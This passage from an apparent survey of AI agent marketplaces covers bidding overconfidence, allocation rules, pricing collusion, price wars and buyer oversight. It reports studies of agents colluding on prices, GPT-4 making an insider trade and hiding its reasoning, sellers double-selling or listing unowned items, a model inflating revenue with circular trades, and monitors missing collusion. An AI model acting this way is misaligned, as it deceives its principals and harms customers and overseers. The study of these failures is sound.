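Ignoring computing costs, a model that estimates its chance of success at 93% bids about 15 cents, and one that estimates 63% bids about $1.17. Both models actually succeeded 81% of the time, so both should have bid about 48 cents. In the simulation, each model bid alone against a random maximum price between $0 and $1. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although with accurate estimates each would have won roughly half. GPT-5.2 earned less than a cent per task, but could have earned 38 cents with perfect predictions of which tasks it could solve. The paper reports that Gemini made the highest profit, 30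 cents per task. This looks too high, because a model that fails 19% of the time and loses $2 per failure should have made less than 10 cents per task under these rules.

A buyer that chooses the lowest bid will therefore tend to hire the most overconfident agent. This happened when the six models competed for 50 of the tasks. In one auction run they solved 23, which the researchers attribute to Gemini's aggressive bidding crowding out better-suited models. They solved 27 when a central router, a language model, assigned each task instead. But an earlier auction run had reached 29, so the difference between the auction and the router could easily be chance.

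Newer models have replaced all six and may assess themselves more accurately. The more dependable remedy is not to rely on agents' self-assessments. When Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model its own past record, its estimates improved, but average profit stayed at about 8 cents. Correcting the estimates from outside may work better. *Agora* (2026), a system that assigns tasks by auction, adjusts each agent's stated confidence before it bids. For one Grok model, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to about 2.

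Fradkin and Krishnan suggest scoring auctions, in which the buyer weighs price against evidence of quality. Suppose a finished job is worth $50 and the buyer pays only on success. One agent asks for $10 and has succeeded 60% of the time on similar jobs, so hiring it is worth 0.6 × ($50 − $10), or $24. Another asks for $12 and has succeeded 90% of the time, so hiring it is worth 0.9 × ($50 − $12), or $34.20, and it should win. If the first agent claims to be 95% sure of success, the buyer ignores the claim. The weakness of this method is that a new agent has no record to score.

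### Who gets the last pair of headphones?

Suppose a shop has ten pairs of headphones left and 500 agents want them. According to Aldridge, the technical standards for agent commerce contain no rule for sharing out scarce goods like these. The survey examines three of the standards. The Model Context Protocol lets agents connect to outside tools and data. The x402 protocol lets an agent pay when a website requires payment. ERC-8004, a draft standard, sets up registries of agents' identities, their customers' feedback and independent checks of their work.

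A shop's trading rule is usually that whoever pays first gets the goods. This is tolerable when the buyers are people, since they arrive at fairly random times, but among agents it rewards the fastest software, just as first-proposal bias rewards the fastest seller.

Stock markets have had this problem for years. One remedy is a batch auction, which collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval and treats them as simultaneous, so being a millisecond faster gives no advantage. In stock markets, however, batching prevents prices from reacting to news between auctions. When Taiwan's exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, shares of small and mid-sized companies became more liquid and their prices more accurate. Headphones don't change in value from one minute to the next, so shoppers would lose little by waiting. The shop would still have to choose among the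 500 agents in the batch, by raising the price, holding a lottery or matching people to products.

Aldridge favours a form of matching in which each agent reports only how much its principal cares about a few features, such as battery life and sound quality, instead of ranking every product. In 100 simulated markets, each with ten shoppers and ten products, the share of shoppers who did worse than the average of a random draw fell from 50% to 16% with this method. But letting the agents choose in turn worked about as well on the study's main measure, and under the matching method an agent could sometimes get a better product by misreporting its principal's preferences. The method also works poorly when all the shoppers want the same thing, because somebody has to get the worst product.

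### Diagon: changing the rules of a labour market

Most of these studies test one rule at a time. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) built a whole market in which agents hire each other, to see how changing one rule affects everything else. The market had 25 agents, five from each of five inexpensive models, with different skills such as coding or data analysis. Each agent received tasks from its principal, had to hire another agent to do them, and could earn money by working for others. The real tasks came from existing tests, so the researchers could measure the quality of the work.

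The agent that posted a task collected sealed bids and chose one based on price, reputation and proposed approach. The contract guaranteed the worker half of its bid, and after seeing the work, the poster decided how much of the other half to pay. The market recorded how much of each bid the poster paid. Every six rounds, it removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

The market produced better work than agents that did all their own tasks, and 1.58 times as much value per task after computing costs. Wealth was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42 on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1. The gain probably came from sending tasks to agents with the right skills, but the two set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

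The contract worked less well. Posters could recognise excellent work and obvious failures but not mediocre work. When work scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, payment was almost unrelated to quality. Posters also underpaid for 14% of the adequate work. A purely selfish poster would have paid only half every time, so most were fairly generous. Those that paid more of what they owed tended to end up richer. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative didn't reliably reduce the underpayment.

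Liu and colleagues tried two changes in enforcement, and neither helped. The first revealed which model each agent ran on. Agents then strongly preferred to trade within their own model family, trade between families collapsed, and neither quality nor wealth improved. The second replaced agents six times as fast, to test whether tougher competition would produce better work. Both quality and wealth fell sharply, perhaps because agents that expect to be replaced soon have little reason to build relationships.

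The market also gives a reason to doubt that transaction costs will fall to zero. Every bid, choice and payment uses tokens, and contracts for a single task weren't worth the cost of arranging them, so Liu and colleagues had to bundle ten similar units of work into each contract. Human firms similarly sign a yearly contract with a cleaner instead of hiring one every evening.

### Designing several rules together

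Chen and colleagues go further and argue that market rules should be designed jointly, because the best setting for one depends on the others. Their evidence comes from a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a forecast. They wrote down their hypotheses before running the simulation. In each simulated world, traders bet for 12 days on up to 60 questions about whether a dataset would be released on time. Ten traders had strong agents, ten had weak agents, and ten traded slowly without agents.

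Running the market involved four jobs: finding evidence, making sure there was always someone to trade with, deciding who had won each bet, and matching orders. The researchers first tuned each job for its own goal, then tuned all four, with an equal budget, for a shared goal that rewarded accurate prices and penalised wrongly settled bets. Tuning the jobs together raised the score by 79%, from 2.62 to 4.69, and did better in 37 of 40 worlds.

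Nearly all of this gain seems to come from one change. The separately tuned exchange used continuous trading, because the researchers assumed it would aim to maximise trading volume. The jointly designed market used batches, and that switch alone raised the score from about 2.5 to 4.7. Batches helped because they stopped agents from trading ahead of slow traders, and made no difference when there were no slow traders. The interaction the researchers predicted between finding evidence and settling bets didn't produce the expected gain. In a smaller test with Claude agents, batches still improved the score but left the slow traders slightly worse off.

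Paying the monitoring agent for every report shrank the stronger agents' advantage but also nearly tripled the number of wrongly settled bets. The researchers had expected repeated reports to mislead weaker models, but Claude Haiku's forecasts hardly changed, so it is unclear why the advantage shrank.

These findings are about prediction markets, where every bet eventually has a right answer that the designer can use to score the rules. A market for sofas has no such answer, so a designer would first have to decide what counts as a good result for buyers and sellers. The finding most likely to carry over is that a rule can be very useful when people and agents trade together but pointless when only agents trade.

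### Would better agents be enough?

Chen and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that we should improve and certify agents and leave the markets alone. There are good reasons for this view. Familiar rules are easier to understand and audit than rules that a learning system keeps adjusting. New rules can backfire, as happened in Diagon when the agents' models were revealed. Some of the problems that new rules would fix arise because agents lack skill. In Hoshino and colleagues' experiment, agents that chose their own negotiating partners sometimes did as well as central matching. Simple auctions would also work much better if models estimated their own abilities accurately. Chen and colleagues accept that existing rules should stay wherever certified agents can meet the goal under them.

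Better agents wouldn't solve congestion, though. In the sofa example, every agent was already doing what was best for its principal, and a more capable one would find still more firms to ask. More capable agents also couldn't increase the supply of headphones beyond the ten pairs available. Chen and colleagues add that trade in a market for lemons collapses because buyers reason correctly, so smarter buyers could make the problem worse.

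For ordinary shopping at posted prices, better agents probably matter more than new rules. The case for new rules is strongest where capacity is limited or replying takes the seller real work, as with builders, rentals and jobs. A small message fee and a public list of available slots would be sensible first steps in those markets, because both are easy to understand and neither requires an agent to know its principal better than it does now.

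## How could a whole market of agents fail?

A market can serve people badly even when every agent in it is honest and follows its instructions. Selling agents may keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Agents that run on the same model may all react to an event in the same way, so that one poor decision is repeated thousands of times. Agents may also respond to one another so quickly that prices collapse before a person can step in.

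### How a threat keeps prices high

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 a unit, and each sets a new price every day. In a demand model used in several studies of pricing agents, sellers that consider only today's profit end up charging $1.47 and earning $22.30 a day each. If both charged $1.93, as a single owner of both shops would, each would earn $33.75 a day.

Either seller could then earn about $41.20 for one day, a gain of about $7.40, by dropping to $1.66 and taking some of its rival's customers. But if the rival responds the next day by charging $1.47, and both sellers stay at that price for a day before going back up, the seller that cut its price first loses $11.45 that day, more than it gained. A seller that expects this response won't cut its price, so customers keep paying about 45 cents too much.

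Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning prices held above the competitive level without any agreement between sellers. It is generally lawful, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper on pricing programs. The American court cases over pricing software have so far involved an agreement between people. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed to fix their prices and then wrote code to apply them.

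*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to charge high prices by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of the profit it expects from each possible price, given the prices that sellers charged recently. It usually picks the price with the best estimate, occasionally tries a random one, and updates one entry in the table after every round. The programs started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate, but their prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

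These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which would be impractical for most shops. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites some evidence from real markets. In a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing software.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the 2020 experiment and got the same high prices, but its results cast doubt on whether the threat of retaliation kept them high. A price cut lasting one round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as expected if retaliation deters undercutting. But the best possible departure from the high price, calculated against each partner's fixed strategy, raised profits by 17.5% on average, and the programs had never tried it. When the researchers paired programs from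 separate runs and stopped them from learning further, coordination fell by 80%. Customers pay too much under either explanation, but a regulator that tests for retaliation could miss sellers whose programs never discovered that undercutting is profitable.

### Reasoning models told not to collude

Language models don't need to practice for so long, because their training already covers price wars. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices for competing sellers in the market described above. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, then set its next price. The agents couldn't send messages. The researchers started prices near $1.47 to see whether they would stay there, and ran each version of the experiment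 20 times. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

In the table, profit gain is how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%).

| Instruction | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek profit gain | GPT-5.4 price | GPT-5.4 profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% | $1.55 | 20% |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% | $1.47 | 0% |

The small model's behaviour looks more like confusion than successful collusion, although Riemer and colleagues describe it as collusion that persists despite instructions. The profits don't fit their description very well. Two sellers that both charged $1.90 in every round would have earned almost the full monopoly profit, so these agents must often have priced far apart or well above $1.93. The researchers also say the instruction made the model less rational. Its customers were certainly worse off,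 but GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction.

Other agents have overreacted when told to avoid collusion. In most of the set-ups reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), they charged about $1.04, which appears to be 29% below the competitive price and barely above cost. Sellers would soon stop using an agent that priced this low.

Reading the agents' reasoning is a poor way to catch collusion, so an overseer would do better to watch their prices. Riemer and colleagues altered the small model's internal activations to push it towards competition or collusion, which moved the average price between $1.49 and $1.77. When a copy of the same model judged the written reasoning, its estimate of the chance of collusion stayed at 32 to 34%, and none of six other models tracked the change either. The reasoning can still affect prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing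 Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which inserting thoughts about price wars into an agent's reasoning raised its prices.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion in larger groups. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed minimum prices by the third round. When they didn't, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because competitors with identical costs would also end up at the same price, and Anthropic doesn't say how high these prices were. The explicit agreements are much clearer evidence. The study reports no attempt to prevent the agreements or the price matching.

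### Would buying agents undo collusion?

A seller that cuts its price gains little if few customers notice. Buying agents that check every shop would send that seller far more business, which makes price cuts more tempting, but sellers' software can read the same prices.

Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day at a high price. One could take the other's customers by charging slightly less, and would then earn almost $200 a day. If its rival took a week to notice, the cut would bring in nearly $700 extra. If the rival's software responded within a minute, the cut would bring in about 7 cents, followed by a price war that could cost the shop up to $100 a day. Fast switching by buyers doesn't help much, because only a minute's worth of customers shop before the price advantage disappears. In its review of earlier research, *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise notes that whether high prices last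 depends on timing and on what sellers can observe.

Buying agents could do more by making price cuts harder to see. If a moving company quotes privately for one job, it can undercut its rivals without their knowing. But the buying agent would have to keep the quote confidential, and an agent trying to bargain has an obvious reason to show it to other firms. Agents could also pool many customers' orders into one large contract. A firm might then cut its price to win a year's worth of orders at once, even if a price war followed.

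Buying agents with predictable biases also give sellers and platforms something new to exploit. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market using measured biases of language models. A platform learned how to rank products while sellers learned how to describe them. The platform put products where agents were likely to choose them, and the sellers' descriptions persuaded the agents to buy. Together, the two strategies harmed consumers more than twice as much as they would have if they had worked independently. The platform and sellers didn't need to communicate, because both profited from the same mistakes by the agents.

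### When agents all make the same choice

Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a software project at the same time, 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In a market, the same tendency could lead every agent to buy from one supplier after a rumour of a shortage. Similarly, freight agents in Ezaki and colleagues' simulation crowded onto a single carrier.

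Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Agents with no way to coordinate wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs. Each agent had a sensible reason to send requests more often, since the others were doing so.

Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on good practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate. A forum would also be dangerous in a market, because agents could use it to agree on how often to send requests, and sellers could use it to agree on prices, as they did over the private channel. The operator would have to restrict what agents could discuss there or let outsiders read it.

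### Agent Bazaar: price wars at machine speed

Two sellers that take turns undercutting each other by 1% will lower the price from $2 to their cost of $1 in about 70 cuts. If people reprice once a week, this takes more than a year, and somebody will probably question it. Software that reprices every second reaches $1 in just over a minute.

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated a price war of this kind, though with one price change a day. Five firms run by language models sold the same product for 365 days. About 30 customers arrived each day, compared a few prices and bought from the cheapest firm they saw. Firms paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads, and left the market permanently if they ran out of money.

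When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. The survivors then charged about three and a half times their cost, so customers got a short period of low prices followed by a monopoly. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and their prices settled at 1.9 times cost.

The researchers then tried "stabilising firms", agents instructed to keep prices above cost and not match competitors' price cuts. This worked when each customer saw only one price, but the market became less stable when customers compared more firms, even though comparison ought to help buyers. When customers compared three firms, bankruptcies with Gemini fell to 7% only when all five firms were stabilising. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed under every model, even if every firm had the instruction.

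Training worked better than instructions. When Karten and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market healthy, the survival rate of ordinary firms competing alongside it rose from zero to 68%. But each training run lasted only 32 days.

The simulation probably exaggerates how easily firms fail. It taxed 5% of each firm's cash every day, which would halve a reserve in two weeks and leave little to cover a bad month. The remedy is also close to collusion, because a firm that refuses to follow price cuts helps its rivals keep prices up. If five firms share 30 customers, each can cover its costs at about $1.33. Prices in the stable markets ranged from $1.45 to $2.69, so some customers paid about twice what the firms needed to stay in business.

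Agent Bazaar also included a used-car market in which one dishonest party posed as several of the 12 sellers (a Sybil attack). The party advertised poor cars as good ones and replaced any identity whose rating fell too low. It took less than 5% of revenue with three false sellers and 10 to 17% with nine, when buyers also made about 40% fewer bids. Honest sellers therefore lost business both to the fraud and because buyers became more cautious. Telling buyers to check prices and ratings against the descriptions cut the fraudulent share by about 30% when half the sellers were false.

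### Keeping agents' markets separate

If such failures are hard to prevent, one could try to contain them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies agent markets by their origin and by their boundary with the human economy. An emergent market develops as people adopt agents, while an intentional one is designed. A permeable boundary lets money, goods and problems pass between the two economies, and an impermeable one blocks them.

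Agent shopping today is emergent and highly permeable, since agents spend dollars in ordinary shops. Anthropic's Project Deal was intentional but still permeable, because agents traded people's real belongings. A simulation like Agent Bazaar is intentional and almost sealed, so bankruptcies in it don't harm real businesses. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately build something else. They worry about a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices.

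One way to separate the agents' market from the rest of the economy is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. If the agents' market crashed, prices in that currency might collapse without directly disrupting shops or wages. People who had paid for the currency would still lose money, and sellers in the market could still collude.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless. An agent that buys a television must buy it from a real shop, so every purchase would cross the boundary and add the delay and cost of exchange. Separation makes more sense for task buyers, which mostly buy computing time, data and other agents' work. But even there, no single company can maintain the boundary, because agents can go to any seller that accepts dollars directly.

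The paper also proposes a separate currency to make access fairer. Each user would receive the same starting budget, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's share, including any unspent money, to their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and want the same hour on a powerful computer. The hour is worth 70 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben. In a second-price auction, Ana wins and pays Ben's bid of 40, which leaves her with the hour and 60 credits. To Ben, that bundle is worth 40 + 60, the same as the 100 credits he still has, so he doesn't envy her. If their budgets had been unequal, Ben might have wanted the hour more and still lost because Ana was richer.

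Even when everyone has the same budget, people with weaker agents can get worse prices, as happened in Project Deal. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem, and add that people without agents would need some other way to take part. The system would also need proof that each budget belonged to a different person, or someone could collect hundreds. I think equal budgets are promising for resources that a university or city already shares among its members. They are much less suited to ordinary shopping, where someone would have to pay for everybody's credits.

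### Halts, limits and a mix of models

A trading halt stops a market, or part of it, when something looks wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that could freeze an agent or hold a transaction within moments and pass difficult cases to people. Halts suit fast failures because they give people time to find the cause. If the agents restart with the same instructions, however, a price war may resume. Halts also don't stop collusion, because a steady high price doesn't trigger them, and they can hurt customers who urgently need to buy.

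Position limits cap how much one party can hold or order at a time. A shop might allow each customer two pairs of headphones, or a platform might allow each agent ten open requests. Such limits would have helped with Anthropic's flooded queue, and they restrict the damage any one malfunctioning agent can do. They are weaker when many agents act alike, because a thousand agents that each stay below a $1,000 limit can still send one supplier nearly $1 million in orders in the same second. Limits must apply to principals as well as to individual agents.

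Using a mix of models addresses the similarity itself, but the evidence for it is uneven. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that differences between agents generally weakened collusion, but that a difference in model size could strengthen it. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Mixing models from different companies had no clear effect on crowding in the freight simulation. Diversity would also require some principals to use a weaker model for the sake of the market as a whole, and few would volunteer. I would therefore start with halts and limits, which a platform can impose on its own, and encourage diversity in goals and information as well as in models.

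## How can people steer the agents that buy for them?

Platform operators can halt trading or limit how much each customer orders, but they don't know what each customer wants. Before a purchase, the customer can answer the agent's questions, write instructions and set spending limits. The customer can also insist on approving purchases, read a record of what the agent did, cancel an order, or withdraw the agent's authority to buy. Each of these controls prevents different mistakes but takes some of the customer's attention or blocks some good purchases.

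### Questions, instructions and limits

Buyers can keep an agent from buying the wrong kind of thing by answering its questions. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the purchase. Suppose one television buyer in four owns a games console, and an unsuitable set is worth $100 less to those who do. Asking about consoles then saves $25 on average, which is worth far more than a few seconds of the buyer's time. A question that saves 5 cents on average isn't worth the interruption. Detailed answers also carry a risk, because they can help sellers work out how much the buyer would pay.

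Instructions prevent mistakes that a person can foresee and describe, such as buying from a shop that doesn't accept returns. A person can write them once and reuse them, so they take little attention. But a language model may weigh an instruction against its other goals. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes agents that were required to choose a certified vendor when another choice would have saved the company money, and argues that the models treated obeying the rule as a cost. Stating the priority ("use a certified vendor even if it costs more") may help. Some instructions affect an agent's manner more than its results. For example, telling Project Deal's agents to bargain hard made little difference to the prices they got.

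The wallet, the card issuer or the company's purchasing software enforces a hard limit by refusing any payment that breaks it, so the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, agents that could write software well were poor judges of when their work justified more spending, and Ramp concludes that the control belongs outside the agent. Ramp has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its agents were spending on computing, not shopping. Still, other researchers have found agents overspending in simulated purchases.

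Hard limits prevent some good purchases. A $600 cap blocks a $610 television even if it would suit the buyer much better than a cheaper one, unless the agent can ask for an exception. A cap on each purchase also needs a cap on total spending, since an agent with a $50 limit per purchase can spend $1,000 in 20 purchases.

### When is a purchase worth checking?

Suppose 2% of an agent's purchases are wrong, and a wrong purchase loses 60% of its price. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.6, or 1.2% of the price. If checking a purchase before approving it takes attention the person values at $1 and catches every error, the check is worthwhile only at prices above about $83, where the expected loss exceeds $1. Below that price, the person does better to accept an occasional mistake.

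This assumes that people read what they approve. Suppose tapping "approve" without reading takes 20 cents' worth of attention and catches no errors. Someone who reads half the requests then spends an average of 60 cents' worth of attention on each and catches half the errors, so asking for approval is worthwhile only above $0.60/(0.012 × 0.5), or $100.

| Share of requests read | Average cost per request | Approval pays above |
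|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $83 |
| 50% | $0.60 | $100 |
| 20% | $0.36 | $150 |
| 10% | $0.28 | $233 |
| 5% | $0.24 | $400 |

People probably read approval requests less carefully when they get more of them. Someone who has to approve every $10 purchase may stop reading and then miss a mistake in a $500 one. If the agent asks only about purchases above a price threshold, people can save their attention for the ones where a mistake would lose them the most money.

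The threshold also depends on how often the agent is wrong. For a repeat coffee order, with an error rate of perhaps 0.2%, requiring approval would be worthwhile only above $833, but at an error rate of 10% the threshold would fall to $17. In Visa's shopping test, 43% of trips failed to produce a suitable purchase or suggestion. At that rate the threshold is about $4, so consumers in 2026 had good reason to require their approval for nearly every purchase.

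When an approval screen shows only the agent's choice, a careful buyer can spot a wrong size but can't see whether the agent rejected a better offer. The screen would be more useful if it also showed the agent's second choice and anything the agent was unsure about.

A second AI could check the buying agent's decisions instead of a person. In Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop, and in a later phase Anthropic added an AI "CEO" that had to approve financial decisions. This takes almost no human attention, but two copies of the same model may overlook the same problem.

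### Logs, cancellation and revocation

A log helps people find mistakes after a purchase and avoid repeating them. Few people will read all of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that reading everything their Claude agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Sampling takes less time, but at a 2% error rate a person would read 50 entries, on average, to find one wrong purchase. Software could instead pick out unusual entries, such as the first order from a new seller.

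The log should not rely on the agent's own account. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* recounts an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which GPT-4 worked as a trading agent under pressure from its manager. It made an illegal insider trade and hid its reasoning when it reported back. The log could instead use the wallet's record of payments and the shop's record of orders, which don't depend on the agent's honesty.

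A buyer can cancel an order that an agent placed by mistake, but the seller bears some of the cost, since it may already have packed the goods or turned away another customer. If agents routinely ordered from three shops and cancelled two of the orders, sellers would start charging for cancellations. A buyer could instead have the agent wait an hour before placing each order. The buyer could review the order during that hour but wouldn't have to, though the item might sell out in the meantime.

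Revocation ends the agent's authority to buy, but it limits the damage only once somebody notices a problem. An agent that wrongly spends $20 a minute will spend $9,600 while its user sleeps for eight hours, whereas a daily cap of $200 would stop it after ten minutes. The user should revoke the authority through the wallet or bank, because telling a malfunctioning agent to stop may not work. The revocation also has to reach any other agents working on the first agent's behalf, and sellers need a way to check that an agent's authority is still valid, which is one purpose of signed mandates.

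### BazaarBench: agents that try too hard

These measures mainly protect the principal, but an agent can also harm the person on the other side of the deal. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated peer-to-peer marketplace for second-hand goods. It ran three markets of 100 agents each, one using GPT-5.5, one GPT-5.4-mini and one DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent had a stock of items from real eBay listings, something to buy, and price limits for buying and selling.

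After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied each market and gave the same 20 agents to the model they wanted to test. The market then ran for seven more days. They tested the three models above as well as GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B, each under three sets of instructions, which made 45 runs:

- **Ordinary instructions** told agents to pursue their principal's interests, but to list only items they owned, describe them truthfully and keep personal information private.
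- **Deadline instructions** added targets of three sales in five days and two purchases in three days, a $400 debt and a tighter price limit. They said explicitly that the pressure was no reason to break rules.
- **Adversarial instructions** told agents to get money out of other users, for example by listing items they didn't own. The original honesty rules stayed in the prompt, so the agents had conflicting orders.

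The researchers traced each failure from when the agent first considered it to the final result. The table adds up the attempts by all five models.

| Attempted failure | Ordinary | Deadline | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating an item's condition | 9 | 6 | 1,056 |
| Listing an item the seller didn't own | 34 | 31 | 233 |
| Promising one item to several buyers | 71 | 107 | 116 |
| Confirming a deal before inspection or delivery | 188 | 202 | 284 |
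| Exposing private details, or moving contact or payment off the platform | 1,011 | 884 | 2,056 |
| Making unsupported claims about reputation | 26 | 40 | 37 |

Many of the privacy failures exposed the very person the agent was acting for. GPT-5.5 chose privacy protection for 150 of the 156 photos it sent under ordinary instructions, while GPT-OSS-120B chose it for none of its 61.

The clearest example of how an agent's eagerness can hurt others is promising one item to several buyers. In one run with ordinary instructions, a GPT-5.5 seller promised its only tablet to a buyer for $27, offered it to a second buyer as a backup, and confirmed both sales. In its recorded reasoning, the seller called this "a potential double sale situation which is problematic". Suppose two buyers each turn up 80% of the time, independently of each other. Promising the item to both raises the seller's chance of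 a sale from 80% to 96%, but 64% of the time both turn up and one makes a wasted trip.

All five models made more of these double promises under deadline pressure. They also agreed to more sales, 1,084 instead of 916, so the rate rose only from 7.8 to 9.9 per hundred sales. The share of sales that agents completed even though the item was unavailable or worse than described didn't rise. It was 15.4% under ordinary instructions and 13.8% under deadlines. In most of these sales, the seller had already sold the item to somebody else.

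With adversarial instructions, the share rose to 33.4%, but the models differed greatly. GPT-5.4 rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5 rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. GPT-5.4-mini listed 22 items it didn't own under both ordinary and adversarial instructions, and its recorded reasoning contained nothing about whether it owned them. A principal who read that reasoning would have missed the problem, but comparing the listings with the inventory revealed it.

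Dishonesty seemed to raise average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent. But the increase depended on a weakness in the simulation. Buyers could inspect items before paying, but the inspection usually returned the quality recorded with the listing, not the actual item's quality. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earnings as if inspections had exposed the problems and buyers had refused those items, the averages were $17.65 and $18.18, too close to tell apart. In the adversarial runs, 38 inspections did show lower quality than advertised, and buyers cancelled 31 of those deals.

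Even the ordinary instructions told agents not to treat the other party's convenience or feelings as their objective, so a gentler prompt might have produced fewer double promises. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

The deadline runs also tested how well agents keep to a written price limit of 80% of the usual price for that type of product. With this instruction, 94.8% of their purchases complied, compared with 70.7% without it. Compliance was 99.6% with GPT-5.4 but 76.9% with GPT-OSS-120B. A wallet that enforced the limit could have blocked the purchases that exceeded it. Similarly, the platform could protect other users by reserving an item as soon as its seller accepted an offer, so that no agent could promise it twice.

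### What financial pressure does to an agent

In BazaarBench, agents faced no real consequence for missing deadlines. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that ran small businesses in a simulated economy, where many of the businesses went bankrupt. Losses changed which tools the agents chose and how often they used them, and the tools that offered a way out of financial trouble were often harmful. The researchers also examined how readily agents complete a purchase when the checkout page hides the purchase's illegal context. They repeated the work in December 2026 with 16 newer models. Because the agents had access to harmful tools, the results don't show how often a real business would face such a choice.

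Threatening to remove an agent may increase harm more than raising its target does. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents tried to earn points called karma. Raising their karma target increased the study's measure of harm by an average of 9.3 percentage points across three models. When the agents were also told that missing the target would remove them from the simulation, the increase was 29.3 points. Telling them that they had been losing for several rounds, or blaming them for it, added nothing.

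Models also respond differently to the same pressure. *CoffeeBench* (2026) had six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that made its revenue or profit look larger. The trades needed a partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no clear link between falling revenue and misleading messages, but it could not rule one out. Its results were compatible with anything from a 72% fall in the odds of such messages to more than a doubling.

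People can reduce the pressure on their agents by telling them that failure is acceptable. According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), an agent with too little time has to choose between failing at its task and skipping safety checks. An instruction such as "Find one by Saturday, or tell me you couldn't" also allows the agent to stop and report that it found nothing. However, the agent may sometimes give up when a longer search would have succeeded.

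### Whom does the agent work for?

Careful instructions won't help much if the developer earns money by steering the agent elsewhere. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers may do this and that no rule requires them to disclose such conflicts of interest.

Suppose two pairs of headphones each cost $150. The first is worth $180 to the buyer and earns the agent's developer a 2% commission, or $3. The second is worth $165 to the buyer and earns the developer 10%, or $15. The buyer gains $30 from the first pair and only $15 from the second, but the developer earns $12 more if the agent chooses the second. The buyer still gets decent headphones and has no reason to complain. Advertising creates the same conflict when sellers pay for a better chance of being recommended.

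Changing how the developer earns money removes some of these incentives:

- If every seller pays the same percentage, the developer has no reason to favour one seller, but it still earns more when the buyer chooses a more expensive product.
- A flat fee per purchase removes that incentive, though advice not to buy still earns nothing, as with Muse.
- A subscription removes both, but the user has to pay it, and the developer can save money by having the agent search less.

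Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, a joint project with the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, aims to build agents that are "loyal by design", meaning that they act transparently, securely and in the consumer's best interests. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* adds that such an agent should understand what the user intends, act predictably, and resist hidden kickbacks. Few developers would openly reject these goals, so the hard part is checking whether agents meet them. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, proposes testing "observable contractual loyalty", which depends on an agent's conduct rather than its motives.

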